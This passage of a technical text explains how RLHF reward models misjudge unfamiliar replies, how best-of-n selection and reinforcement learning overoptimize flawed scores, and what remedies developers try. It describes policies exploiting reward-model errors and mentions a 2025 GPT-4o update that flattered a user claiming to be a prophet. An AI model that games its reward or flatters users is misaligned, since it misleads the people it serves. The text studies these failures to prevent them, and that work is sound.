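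Other critics object that adaptation can be good for people. A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess has adapted to having fewer options, and it would be odd to call her love of chess a mistake. Setting aside what people say they want also risks disrespecting them, because anyone who does so has to use some other standard instead. Nussbaum's and Khader's accounts both depend on a view of what a good life contains.

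These philosophical arguments, drawn mostly from studies of poverty and development, show why a refusal can be hard to interpret, though they provide no evidence that adaptation affects the data used to train reward models. Suppose Maria, Tom and Ines each have 10 hours of help, and all three turn down task C. Maria dislikes it, Tom would like it but has no hours to spare, and Ines stopped thinking about it years ago because it was never on offer. A reward model trained on their choices would learn the same thing from each. If they each had 20 hours, Tom would ask for C, but Ines might refuse again, as Maria would. To tell Maria and Ines apart, someone would have to let them both try C for a while and then ask again.

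## How reward models score options unlike their training data

A reward model trained on sound preferences can still misjudge replies that nobody compared. This can happen even if people noticed every option they had and would make the same choices with more time or money. Machine-learning researchers use the term *distribution shift* for a difference between the options in the training data and those the model scores in use.

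### Accuracy and length

Suppose a reward model scores answers by adding up just two features, accuracy and length. In every training pair, one answer has one fewer factual error and is 100 words longer, and people choose that answer by 3 to 1. The predicted log-odds of that choice are the weight on one avoided error plus the weight on 100 words, so any two weights that add up to ln 3, or about 1.10, fit the data equally well. But different pairs of weights give different predictions once the policy can write answers that are both short and accurate.

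| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Predicted share choosing the longer, more accurate answer | Predicted share choosing a shorter, more accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | −0.40 | 75% | 87% |
| 1.10 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 75% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.10 | 75% | 25% |

All four models have the same loss on the training data, and a million more pairs of the same kind would not separate them.

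The training algorithm selects one of these weightings for reasons unrelated to what people want. If both weights start at zero, ordinary gradient descent raises each in proportion to how much its feature differs within the pairs, which here gives 0.55 and 0.55. But if length is measured in tens of words, it differs by 10 units in each pair, while accuracy still differs by 1. The same algorithm then produces a model that attributes 99% of the preference to length and predicts that only 25% of people will choose the short, accurate answer. In real reward models, the features that vary most in the model's internal representation tend to be favored in the same way.

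In real data, length and quality are correlated, but imperfectly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer agrees with about 57% of human choices in both Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and notes that RLHF greatly amplifies slight biases like this. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language-model judges on pairs of answers written to differ in one feature, such as length. The models preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of cases and the wordier one in 60.1%. For vague answers and answers full of jargon, their preferences diverged from people's more than half the time. The researchers traced these biases to the training data. Further training on pairs built to break such correlations reduced the average divergence by 6.9%.

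Another remedy is to add pairs of equally good answers that differ only in length and label them as ties. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites an analysis that found such ties reduce reliance on misleading features overall. In the example, ties would push the weight on length to zero and leave a weight of 1.10 on accuracy. This remedy depends on the developer's decision that length doesn't matter, but people sometimes want the longer answer. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, two other ways of removing the link to length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer response.

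Reward models that fit the same data can differ only on pairs outside that data, so tests on those pairs are the most informative. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, search a large pool of unlabeled prompts for the cases where two reward models disagree most, and ask a judge which model is right only in those cases.

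### Coverage

The same reasoning works for any number of features. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a common set-up in which a reply's score is a weighted sum of known features. The log-odds in a comparison then depend only on *x*, the list of differences between the two replies' features. Let *d* be the same list for a new comparison. A standard result in statistics says that, with high probability, the error in the predicted log-odds for the new pair is no larger than the *confidence width*:

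width = *c* × √(*d*ᵀ S⁻¹ *d*), where S = λI + [sum of *x xᵀ* over all training comparisons]

The matrix S records how often, and how strongly, the training pairs differed in each direction. The square root is small if many of them differed in the way the new pair does, and large if few did. The constant *c* sets the level of confidence, and λI is a small term that keeps the formula finite in directions in which no training pair differed. The width also grows in proportion to the difference between the two options. If only length differs, the width for a twelve-line poem and a forty-line one is seven times the width for a twelve-line poem and a sixteen-line one.

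Theorists of preference learning often express the same idea as a *coverage coefficient*. Consider every way in which the fitted weights could be wrong, and write *e* for the error in the weights. Then

C = the largest possible value of (*e* · *d*)² / [average of (*e* · *x*)² over the training comparisons]

C is the largest possible ratio of the squared error on the new pair to the average squared error in training. If C is 100, the error on the new pair can be ten times the typical training error. If C is infinite, the model can be wrong about the new pair without making any error on the training data, as in the example with accuracy and length. With *n* comparisons and a negligible λ, the width is *c* × √(C/*n*).

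The table covers the case where the more accurate answer is sometimes the shorter one and people's choices are close to even. It shows how precisely 1,000 comparisons determine the log-odds that people choose a short, accurate answer over a long, less accurate one.

| Training pairs in which the more accurate answer is shorter | Coverage coefficient | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | ±0.18 |
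| 5% | 20 | ±0.55 |
| 1% | 100 | ±1.24 |
| None | Infinite | No limit |

When only ten pairs in a thousand are informative, the margin of error is wider than the 1.10 gap the model is meant to explain. Most of the other 990 comparisons do not help answer this question.

The coefficient also applies to a whole policy, with *d* as the average difference between the replies it writes and some reference replies. The coverage needed depends on how the developer uses the scores. An algorithm that subtracts the width from each score can match a good policy if the data cover that policy's replies. An algorithm that uses the scores unadjusted needs data covering everything the policy might learn to write, because one overestimated reply is enough to lead it to a worse policy.

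These guarantees assume that the model uses the right features and that each has a constant effect. If people like longer poems up to twelve lines and dislike them beyond that, more comparisons of short poems only make the model more confident in a wrong prediction about long ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines this kind of misfit during training. A reward model fitted to the starting policy's replies gives an inconsistent estimate for the updated policy, so more data from the starting policy would not remove the error. The proposed method retrains the reward model with more weight on comparisons of replies that the updated policy is more likely to write. It did significantly better than the usual approach on summaries and chatbot replies. But reweighting cannot add information about kinds of replies that the starting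 policy never wrote.

The range of people in the training data matters, as the range of options does. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) derives an error bound that does not shrink to zero as a fixed group of raters makes more comparisons, because the group may differ from other people. For a given number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a newly drawn rater.

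### Values tied to surface features

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied a close counterpart of the accuracy and length problem. They tested whether language models that see a person's choices infer the value behind them or a superficial feature that always accompanies that value.

In the first phase, a model reads about a user's choices between two AI assistants. For instance, the user always chooses an assistant that avoids harm and speaks formally over one that promotes justice and speaks informally. The value and the style predict these choices equally well. The second phase swaps the styles to separate the two, and the model has to predict whether the user would choose an assistant that avoids harm but speaks informally or one that promotes justice but speaks formally. The benchmark's score is the share of predictions that follow the value rather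 than the style.

The researchers used eleven values. Six, such as keeping promises and correcting past mistakes, came from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties. The other five, such as tradition and security, came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work. For the surface features, they had a language model propose contrasts like formal and informal address, and kept 20 that crowdworkers rated as shallow, neutral and widely applicable. They sampled 400 combinations across eight settings, including healthcare and finance. They tested nine models on 12,000 questions each, and each question followed 5, 20 or 40 examples of the user's choices.

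The average score was 0.30. Scores ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, all below the 0.50 expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family. Scores also varied somewhat with the user's preferred value, and the score was 0.51 when that value was tradition.

The score stayed at about 0.30 when the number of examples rose from 5 to 40, as the coverage coefficient would predict, because every example tied the same value to the same feature. A prediction based on style is therefore also consistent with the user's choices. The score measures whether the models favor the value or the style when the examples fit both, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction.

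Explicitly telling the models to generalize by the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning often focused on surface features. The models could recognize the values when told which ones the options expressed, so the difficulty seems to be inferring them from choices. People predicted a user's choice correctly in 91% of cases, but they too had been told the user's value, so this is not a human score on the main test.

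All nine models were general language models from 2025 or earlier that were given examples in a prompt. A reward model learns from far more comparisons, in which values and style are only partly correlated. The benchmark shows a strong bias towards surface features in the kind of model developers use to build reward models, but it doesn't show how much of that bias would remain after training on real preference data.

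### Reward models away from home

Testing a reward model on preference data it wasn't trained on gives a more direct answer. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this with three public collections of comparisons about helpfulness. The table shows how often reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the recorded choice.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
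|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 18 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than on HelpSteer3. It loses about 7 of those points because Anthropic Helpful is a harder test, where even the model trained on that dataset gets only 72.6%. It loses about 12 because it learned from different data. Across all the collections and both model families in the study, including a second set about harmlessness, the loss from training on different data averaged 5.2 points.

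These collections differ in the length of their replies and in who judged them and how. Preferred replies average 389 tokens (words or parts of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. HelpSteer3 uses graded judgments from several people, Anthropic Helpful uses simple choices by people, and UltraFeedback uses ratings by GPT-4. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from judges who wanted different things, which no reward model could have learned from the original data. The figures are an upper limit on how badly the models extended one group's preferences to new replies.

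Le and colleagues mainly studied reward models trained on labels from a smaller model, and tried to make them transfer better. Their method, ANCHOR, penalizes training that moves the model's internal representation of a reply far from where pretraining left it. On unfamiliar collections, this reduced the average shortfall against a model trained on those collections from 6.4 points to 5.5. Using the original labels without the penalty left a shortfall of 5.2 points. Better labels and more cautious training can't do much about the remaining shortfall, because the old collection doesn't show how the new one differs.

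*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of newer chatbots by training language-model judges to tell correct answers from incorrect ones on answers by older, weaker models, then testing them on answers by stronger ones. On a set of olympiad-style math problems, the weaker models solved 17 to 26% at the first attempt and the stronger ones 42 to 50%. Every judge was less accurate on the stronger models' answers. Unfamiliarity was part of the problem, because retraining on strong answers consistently improved accuracy on the same test. Strong models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. Judges trained on strong answers handled weak answers better than judges trained on weak answers handled strong ones. All the judges also did worse on questions that were not in their training data.

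In some older results too, changing the responses seems to lower accuracy more than changing the prompts. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports a reward model whose accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.3% when researchers translated the prompts into other languages, and to 65.7% when they replaced some words in the responses at random. But random words also damage the responses, which could make it harder for anyone to tell which one is better. New prompts may still lower accuracy. Reward models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* (2025), which uses newly collected human prompts, than on the original RewardBench. Its developers also intended the test to be harder, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from the new prompts.

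A reward model can also remain reliable when it scores answers from a new model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers adjusted its estimates using answers from four models, then froze the judge and used it to train a fifth, Qwen3-1.7B. Across 25,600 answers per run, the judge's average estimate never exceeded the new model's true accuracy, even as that model's answers changed. The answers grew longer during training, but the extra length did not earn more reward. The questions had an answer key, so correctness meant the same thing for all five models. It is harder to check whether judgments of tone or clarity carry over as well.

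High accuracy on familiar data doesn't guarantee that a reward model will score unfamiliar options well. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges that write out their reasoning with judges that give only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on static tests, but the verdict-only judges generally trained better policies, as scored by a separate reference model. In one comparison, an early version of a judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later, more accurate version. The paper suggests that the policy's new replies may have affected the two kinds of judge differently, but treats this as a hypothesis, partly because the reference model's judgments may also have shifted.

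### When the request changes what counts as better

Many users want a different reply from the one the average annotator prefers, and they often say so. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adjust to such requests. Language models wrote four answers to the same request in clearly different styles, varying formality, length, technical level, objectivity and organization. Another model then wrote four new requests, each making one of the answers the best fit. For example, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits someone who asks for precise wording, while a chatty explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers. The benchmark has 1,097 such sets, and each request comes in three wordings.

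Of the 24 reward models tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was the most accurate on pairs, choosing the fitting answer over another one 69.97% of the time. When models had to pick the fitting answer from all four, the best accuracy was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing. Some models also ranked the answers differently when only the wording of the request changed. Skywork gave the same ranking for all three wordings in 58% of cases. The much larger Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four answers at once, was almost as accurate on pairs but gave the same ranking in only 16% of cases.

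An error here can mean that the reward model scored answers on general qualities, such as thoroughness and organization, when the request called for something else, or that the request didn't clearly favor one answer. Language models wrote both the requests and the answers, and the researchers inspected a fifth of the sets by hand. The way they built each set determined which answer counted as correct, and no users recorded which answer they preferred. The low scores are good evidence that these models often fail to account for a stated preference, but measuring the error rate for real users would require real requests.

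### Differences that people fail to see

The usual remedy for poor coverage is to collect comparisons of the new replies. That works only if people can see what separates them, which becomes harder as chatbots improve and their mistakes become subtler. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the problem with one formula:

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × (value of A − value of B)

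The values are those a person would assign after considering everything relevant. The multiplier β measures how strongly the difference in value affects the choice, and can vary from pair to pair. η represents influences unrelated to that difference, such as a reply's position on the screen or a familiar format.

Suppose one of two answers about a medicine leaves out a dangerous interaction, and fully informed readers would prefer the other by 20 to 1, a difference in value of about 3. If the omission is hard to notice and β is 0.05, the log-odds are only 0.15 and the vote is 54 to 46. Two answers of nearly equal value, judged with full attention, could produce the same vote. A standard reward model learns a gap of 0.15 in both cases, so it barely penalizes the policy for the dangerous omission.

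Collecting more votes doesn't solve this, because votes can only be used to estimate β multiplied by the difference in value, not either one separately. Xing also proves that if η can take any value for each pair, every possible ranking of the answers is compatible with the same votes. Even when β is known, the information in each vote falls with the square of β, so learning as much at a β of 0.05 as at a β of 1 takes about 400 times as many votes.

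Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, three answers A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0, and η is zero. Suppose B and C make the same points, so readers quickly see what is wrong with C. Suppose also that A takes a different approach and is hard to compare with either. The figures below are for one of the scales Xing considers.

| Pair | Difference in value | β | Log-odds | Votes for the better answer |
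|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

The majority is right in every pair. But if all three pairs appear equally often, a fitted Bradley-Terry model scores B about 0.12 above A, which implies that 53% of people prefer B to A when 60% actually prefer A. This happens because B's large margin over C raises its average share of the votes to 64%, while A's average is 60%. Copies distorted average win rates for the same reason.

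### Looking for uneven attention in votes

Under the product rule, the log-odds around any loop add up to zero. In the example, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.4, 2.0 and −0.4, which add up to 2.0, so no scores can fit all three. Xing looked for loops that break this rule in 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots. Patterns that no set of scores can represent made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time (*p* = 0.008).

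The departure is real but small. It worsens the fit of the best-fitting scores by 0.0034 bits per vote, or perhaps 0.0013 after a correction for noise. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened to *p* = 0.06. The result also doesn't show that attention is the cause, since pooling votes over different prompts and people can create loops too. The test would also miss some distortions. If voters always give confident answers a bonus, the loops still add up to zero, and the reward model learns the bonus as if it were value.

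Arena votes between near-copies are unusually lopsided. Bakshi and colleagues point out that this counts against a simple attention account, which predicts close votes. But near-copies also draw more ties, so voters who notice no difference may be choosing a tie and dropping out of the count, leaving the votes of those who noticed one.

Decision times could help separate close calls from hidden differences. Xing reanalyzed 31,854 judgments by 25 people who chose which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The same objective difference affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. Average decision time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference, so it carried information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not. Sun and colleagues prove that a simple one-layer transformer can remain wrong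 about a new person's preferences no matter how many of that person's choices it is given, and that adding decision times can correct this. Neither result shows whether decision times would help with long texts, where a reader who doesn't notice that an answer omits a drug interaction has no reason to slow down.

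## What happens when the best of many options is selected

Accuracy tests average a reward model's mistakes over many replies, but keeping only the highest-scoring reply favors replies the model overrates. The score of the reply a policy keeps is therefore probably too high. Having more replies to choose from also makes it more likely that at least one is badly overrated. As a result, the new options that reach users are not a random sample of what the policy can write.

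The simplest kind of selection is *best-of-n*. The policy generates *n* replies to a request, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning, the usual last step of RLHF, selects more gradually.

### How much of a winning score is error

Suppose each reply's score is its true value to people plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of 4 scores then averages 1.46, and the best of 16 averages 2.50. In both cases, half of the winning score is error on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors: the true value's share of the expected score equals its share of the variance. If the error had three times the variance of the true value, true value would make up a quarter of the winning score on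 average.

The true value of the winner still rises with *n*, from 0.73 at 4 replies to 1.25 at 16. With normal errors it keeps rising, though more and more slowly.

Suppose another reward model scores 999 replies in 1,000 perfectly but adds a random amount in the thousands to the score of the remaining one. Whenever such a reply is among the options, it gets the highest score, although its true value is only average.

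| Replies (*n*) | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's true value, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

On random pairs of replies, the reward model with rare huge errors picks the better reply 99.9% of the time, and the one with normal errors does so 75% of the time. But when each model selects from 1,000 replies, the one with normal errors selects better replies.

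In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that selecting replies for high scores can fail when the scoring errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value does, the average true value of replies scoring above a threshold falls back to the average for all replies as the threshold rises. This happens because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error on an ordinary reply. The theorem doesn't directly cover best-of-*n*, but the winning score there also passes any threshold as *n* grows. If the error's tail is light enough, as a normal distribution's is, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value above the threshold instead grows without limit.

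### How far selection moves the policy

*Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how much a new policy differs from the original one:

KL = average of ln [P_new(*y*) / P_original(*y*)] over replies *y* written by the new policy

The KL divergence of a new policy from the original is zero if the two are identical, and large if the new policy often writes replies that the original would hardly ever write. Researchers long used the formula ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound. The bound is 0.64 for 4 replies, 1.84 for 16 and 5.91 for 1,000.

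In one example, a policy can write only two replies and writes each half the time. Best-of-*n* returns the worse reply only if all *n* samples are that reply, which has probability 1/2^*n*. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as *n* increases. The formula is accurate when the policy seldom writes the same reply twice, as with long texts.

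Best-of-*n* also has a built-in limit that reinforcement learning lacks. It cannot make any reply more than *n* times as likely, because the reply has to be among the *n* samples. A reply that the policy writes once in a billion attempts will appear at most once in a million under best-of-1,000.

### The 2022 experiments

Gao and colleagues measured *overoptimization*, the loss of true value when selection by an imperfect score goes too far. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used its scores to label pairs of replies, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and selected replies with the smaller models. They then scored the selected replies with the large model and treated those scores as the truth.

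The smaller models' scores kept rising as selection became stronger, while the true score rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the true gain:

best-of-n: gain = *d* × (α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gain = *d* × (α − β ln *d*)

Here α describes the initial benefit of selection, and β describes how quickly the harm builds up. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using results with up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted results with up to 60,000.

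Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal selection pressure. If the reward models' only errors had been independent and normally distributed, the true score would never have fallen. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike the reward model's training data.

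Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimization, with GPT-4 judging quality.

### Newer models

In recent tests on small open models, the outcome depended heavily on the reward model. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, had three models answer grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark. These problems have known answers, so the researchers could measure the true value of each response directly, although that value was correctness, not preference.

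Selecting the best of 256 answers with OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points for Gemma-2-2B but lowered it by 0.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B and by 1.5 for Qwen3.5-4B. The average score of the selected answers kept rising for all three as the number of candidates grew. Selecting with a Skywork reward model of 1.7 billion parameters improved accuracy for all three, by 23.7 points in Gemma's case. The two reward models are nearly the same size, so size is unlikely to explain the difference.

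### Why there is a best number of replies

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the rise and fall with a bound on how far best-of-n falls short of some good policy. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the original policy's replies. Let C measure coverage, here how many times likelier the good policy is than the original to write its own replies, on average. If rewards run from 0 to 1, then apart from constants and a logarithm, the shortfall is at most

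C/*n* + ε√*n*

The C/*n* term is the loss from sampling too few replies to find a good one, and the ε√*n* term is the loss from scoring errors. Selection makes no reply more than *n* times as likely, so it multiplies the mean squared error by at most *n* and the typical error by at most √*n*. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.20 for 100 replies, but about 1, the whole range of rewards, for 10 replies or 10,000.

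Huang and colleagues also prove that other methods can reduce the shortfall to about ε√C, or 0.03 in this example. Best-of-n cannot generally match this, even with the ideal *n*.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n using different measures. They measure quality by how often a selected reply beats one from the original policy, and the reward model's error by the share of pairs it orders wrongly. By this standard, best-of-n with the right *n* is as good as any method, up to a logarithmic factor. It still fails when *n* is too large, because the possible harm grows roughly as *n* times the error rate. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 can therefore do serious damage once *n* reaches the hundreds, as in the example with rare huge errors.

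Developers have four main ways to limit this damage. These methods address whether the reward model scores new replies as people would, or how much harm follows if it doesn't. Developers can't use them to learn whether people still rank the old replies the same way, or how people's choices would be spread over a larger set.

### Staying close to the original policy

According to Lambert, the most common method as of 2026 is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. The penalty discourages replies that the starting model would seldom write, where the scores are least reliable, but it doesn't correct any scores.

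In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty brought no measurable improvement in the true score at a given KL divergence. It only made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping training early. The penalty can therefore avoid losses after the true score peaks, but it can also prevent gains before then. The GSM8K results show how large these losses and gains can be. Limiting Qwen to a single answer avoids the 1.5-point loss from best-of-256 with OASST, but limiting Gemma in the same way would forgo a 23.7-point gain with the Skywork model.

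Heavy-tailed errors can make the penalty useless. Suppose the original policy writes a particular worthless reply once in a million times, and the reward model scores it 10,000. A new policy that writes this reply 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before raises its average score by about 100, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence while being no more useful than the original.

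Tests by Kwa and colleagues suggest that the reward models of the time didn't have this problem. The scores that one model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 replies looked roughly normal. They also searched for text that would score as high as possible. The best they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13, and this would have raised the average score by less than 0.03. But light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice.

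### Penalizing uncertain scores

Another approach is *pessimism*, which means giving less weight to a high score when there is little evidence for it. Huang and colleagues apply it when selecting the reply. Their method picks at random from the replies scoring above a cut-off, and a reply's probability of being picked grows with how far its score exceeds the cut-off. A more cautious setting lowers the cut-off and spreads the choice over more replies. As more replies are generated, the method therefore doesn't rely increasingly on the single highest score.

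Tests of the method used up to 8,192 answers per problem from the model Phi-3-Mini. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with taking a single answer. MATH is a set of harder problems.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
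| Llama-RM | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

Pessimism clearly helped with OASST on GSM8K, where best-of-n did harm. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favors pessimism, because the researchers used its best setting in each case but did not tune *n* for best-of-n.

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule of picking at random from a fixed top fraction of the replies. In the example with rare huge errors, only 1.6% of the replies in the top sixteenth are overrated. A random pick from that sixteenth has an average true value of about 1.9, however many replies the policy writes, whereas the highest-rated of 10,000 replies is worth nothing.

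Developers can apply the same caution when choosing *n*. Schweisthal and colleagues use a log with one checked answer per problem to estimate how accurate best-of-*n* would be. They use each answer's rank among other samples from the same model to calculate how much more often best-of-*n* would select it than a single draw would. For example, an answer that outscores 99% of the other samples is about 20 times as likely to be selected by best-of-256. The estimates become unreliable for large *n* because few logged answers rank high enough to affect them much. At *n* = 256, a log of 3,973 problems provides only about as much information as 25 problems would.

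Their cautious rule therefore subtracts a margin of error from the estimated gain for each *n* and picks the *n* with the highest result. If no result is positive, it keeps a single answer. The table compares this rule with two others over 100 repetitions. A choice counts as harmful if it lowers accuracy.

| How *n* was chosen | Qwen with OASST, change in points | Qwen with OASST, harmful choices | Gemma with Skywork, change in points |
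|---|---|---|---|
| Always 256 | −1.50 | 100% | +23.71 |
| Highest estimated accuracy | −0.82 | 73% | +22.91 |
| Highest gain after subtracting the margin | −0.19 | 14% | +20.57 |

The cautious rule avoided most of the harm with the weak reward model but gave up about 3 points with the strong one. The rule needs some checked answers, which for tone or style would require new human ratings.

### Combining several reward models

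An *ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models. If four models have independent errors of equal size, averaging their scores cuts the error variance to a quarter. In the example with normal errors, this raises the true value of the reply chosen from 16 from 1.25 to 1.58. If all four models share half of the error variance, the value rises only to 1.39, and if they all make the same errors, it doesn't rise at all. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors, such as a preference for length that can't be separated from quality in the data.

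Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested ensembles of reward models from successive rounds of training. Averaging their scores was not significantly better than using the latest model alone. Taking the lowest score, so that a reply needed a high score from every model, worked much better when the reward models had 160 million parameters than when they had 70 million. By the fourth round, it came close to the best method in the study, training one model on all the comparisons collected so far.

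*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) reports that calibrating the weight given to each model in an ensemble reduced the harm from overrated answers in math and questions about images. It also stresses that ensembles work better when their members are diverse. An ensemble can correct scores for new replies only where its members disagree, so it cannot detect a mistake they all make.

### Comparing the policy's own replies

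Developers can also repeat the whole process, collecting new comparisons of the replies the policy now writes. This fills gaps in the preference data where selection has made them matter most.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that dividing the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds adds β*d* ln *k* to the true gain, if α and β stay the same in every round. At the distance where the true gain from a single round peaks, two rounds would give 1.7 times that gain, three rounds 2.1 times and four rounds 2.4 times.

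Wolf and colleagues ran four such rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters, again using a larger reward model in place of people. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. After one round, true scores dropped sharply at a KL divergence of about 200, to below the original policy's level. After four rounds, they stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Most methods improved little after the third round, and nothing the researchers tried eliminated overoptimization entirely.

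The two choices that mattered most were which comparisons to train the reward model on and which policy to start each round from. Reward models trained on comparisons from every round did better than those trained only on the latest ones. Restarting each round from the original policy was safer than continuing from the previous round's policy, because policies that had overoptimized seldom recovered fully, even with a better reward model.

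New comparisons can't correct a bias in people's own choices. Lambert describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the chatbot extremely flattering. When a user claimed to feel like a god and a prophet, it called this "incredibly powerful". He notes that preference data can reinforce such behavior if the data weight supportiveness too heavily and accuracy too lightly. A reward model that scores flattery highly may then predict people's choices correctly, so more choices of the same kind would only confirm the score.

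Collecting preferences over new pairs also doesn't measure how a third reply would change people's judgment of the first two. The experiments with repeated rounds could not have detected this effect, because they replaced people with a reward model that scored each reply separately. If a chatbot offers users four drafts to choose from, developers need to collect people's choices from sets of four drafts written by the current policy.

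## How to test whether preferences transfer

A developer who has recorded only choices between pairs of replies can test whether those choices predict choices from larger sets. Some people choose between two replies, and others choose from the same two plus a third. The developer then trains a reward model only on the choices between pairs and checks how well it predicts the choices from three.

### The experiment

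Suppose the developer picks 1,000 prompts and writes two replies to each, A and B, plus a third reply, C, of a known kind, such as a near-copy of B. For each prompt, a random draw decides which menu a participant sees:

- *Small menu:* A and B.
- *Large menu:* A, B and C.
- *Check pair:* A and C, or B and C.

The developer trains the reward model only on choices between A and B. The model's scores may be too far apart or too close together even for familiar replies. The developer can correct this by multiplying all the scores by one number, chosen to match some choices between A and B that were held back from training. The developer then freezes the model and records its forecasts before looking at any choices that involve C.

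The check pairs are there because a forecast for the large menu can fail for two reasons. People may choose differently when they see three replies, or the reward model may have scored C wrongly. With the check pairs, each question about transfer has its own measurement:

1. *Do people still rank the old options the same way?* Compare the log-odds of A over B on the small and large menus, and count the prompts on which the majority switches.
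2. *Do the old data predict how choices spread over the larger menu?* Forecast the shares from people's pairwise odds, including the check pairs. Half the sum of the differences from the actual shares is the percentage of choices that the forecast misplaced.
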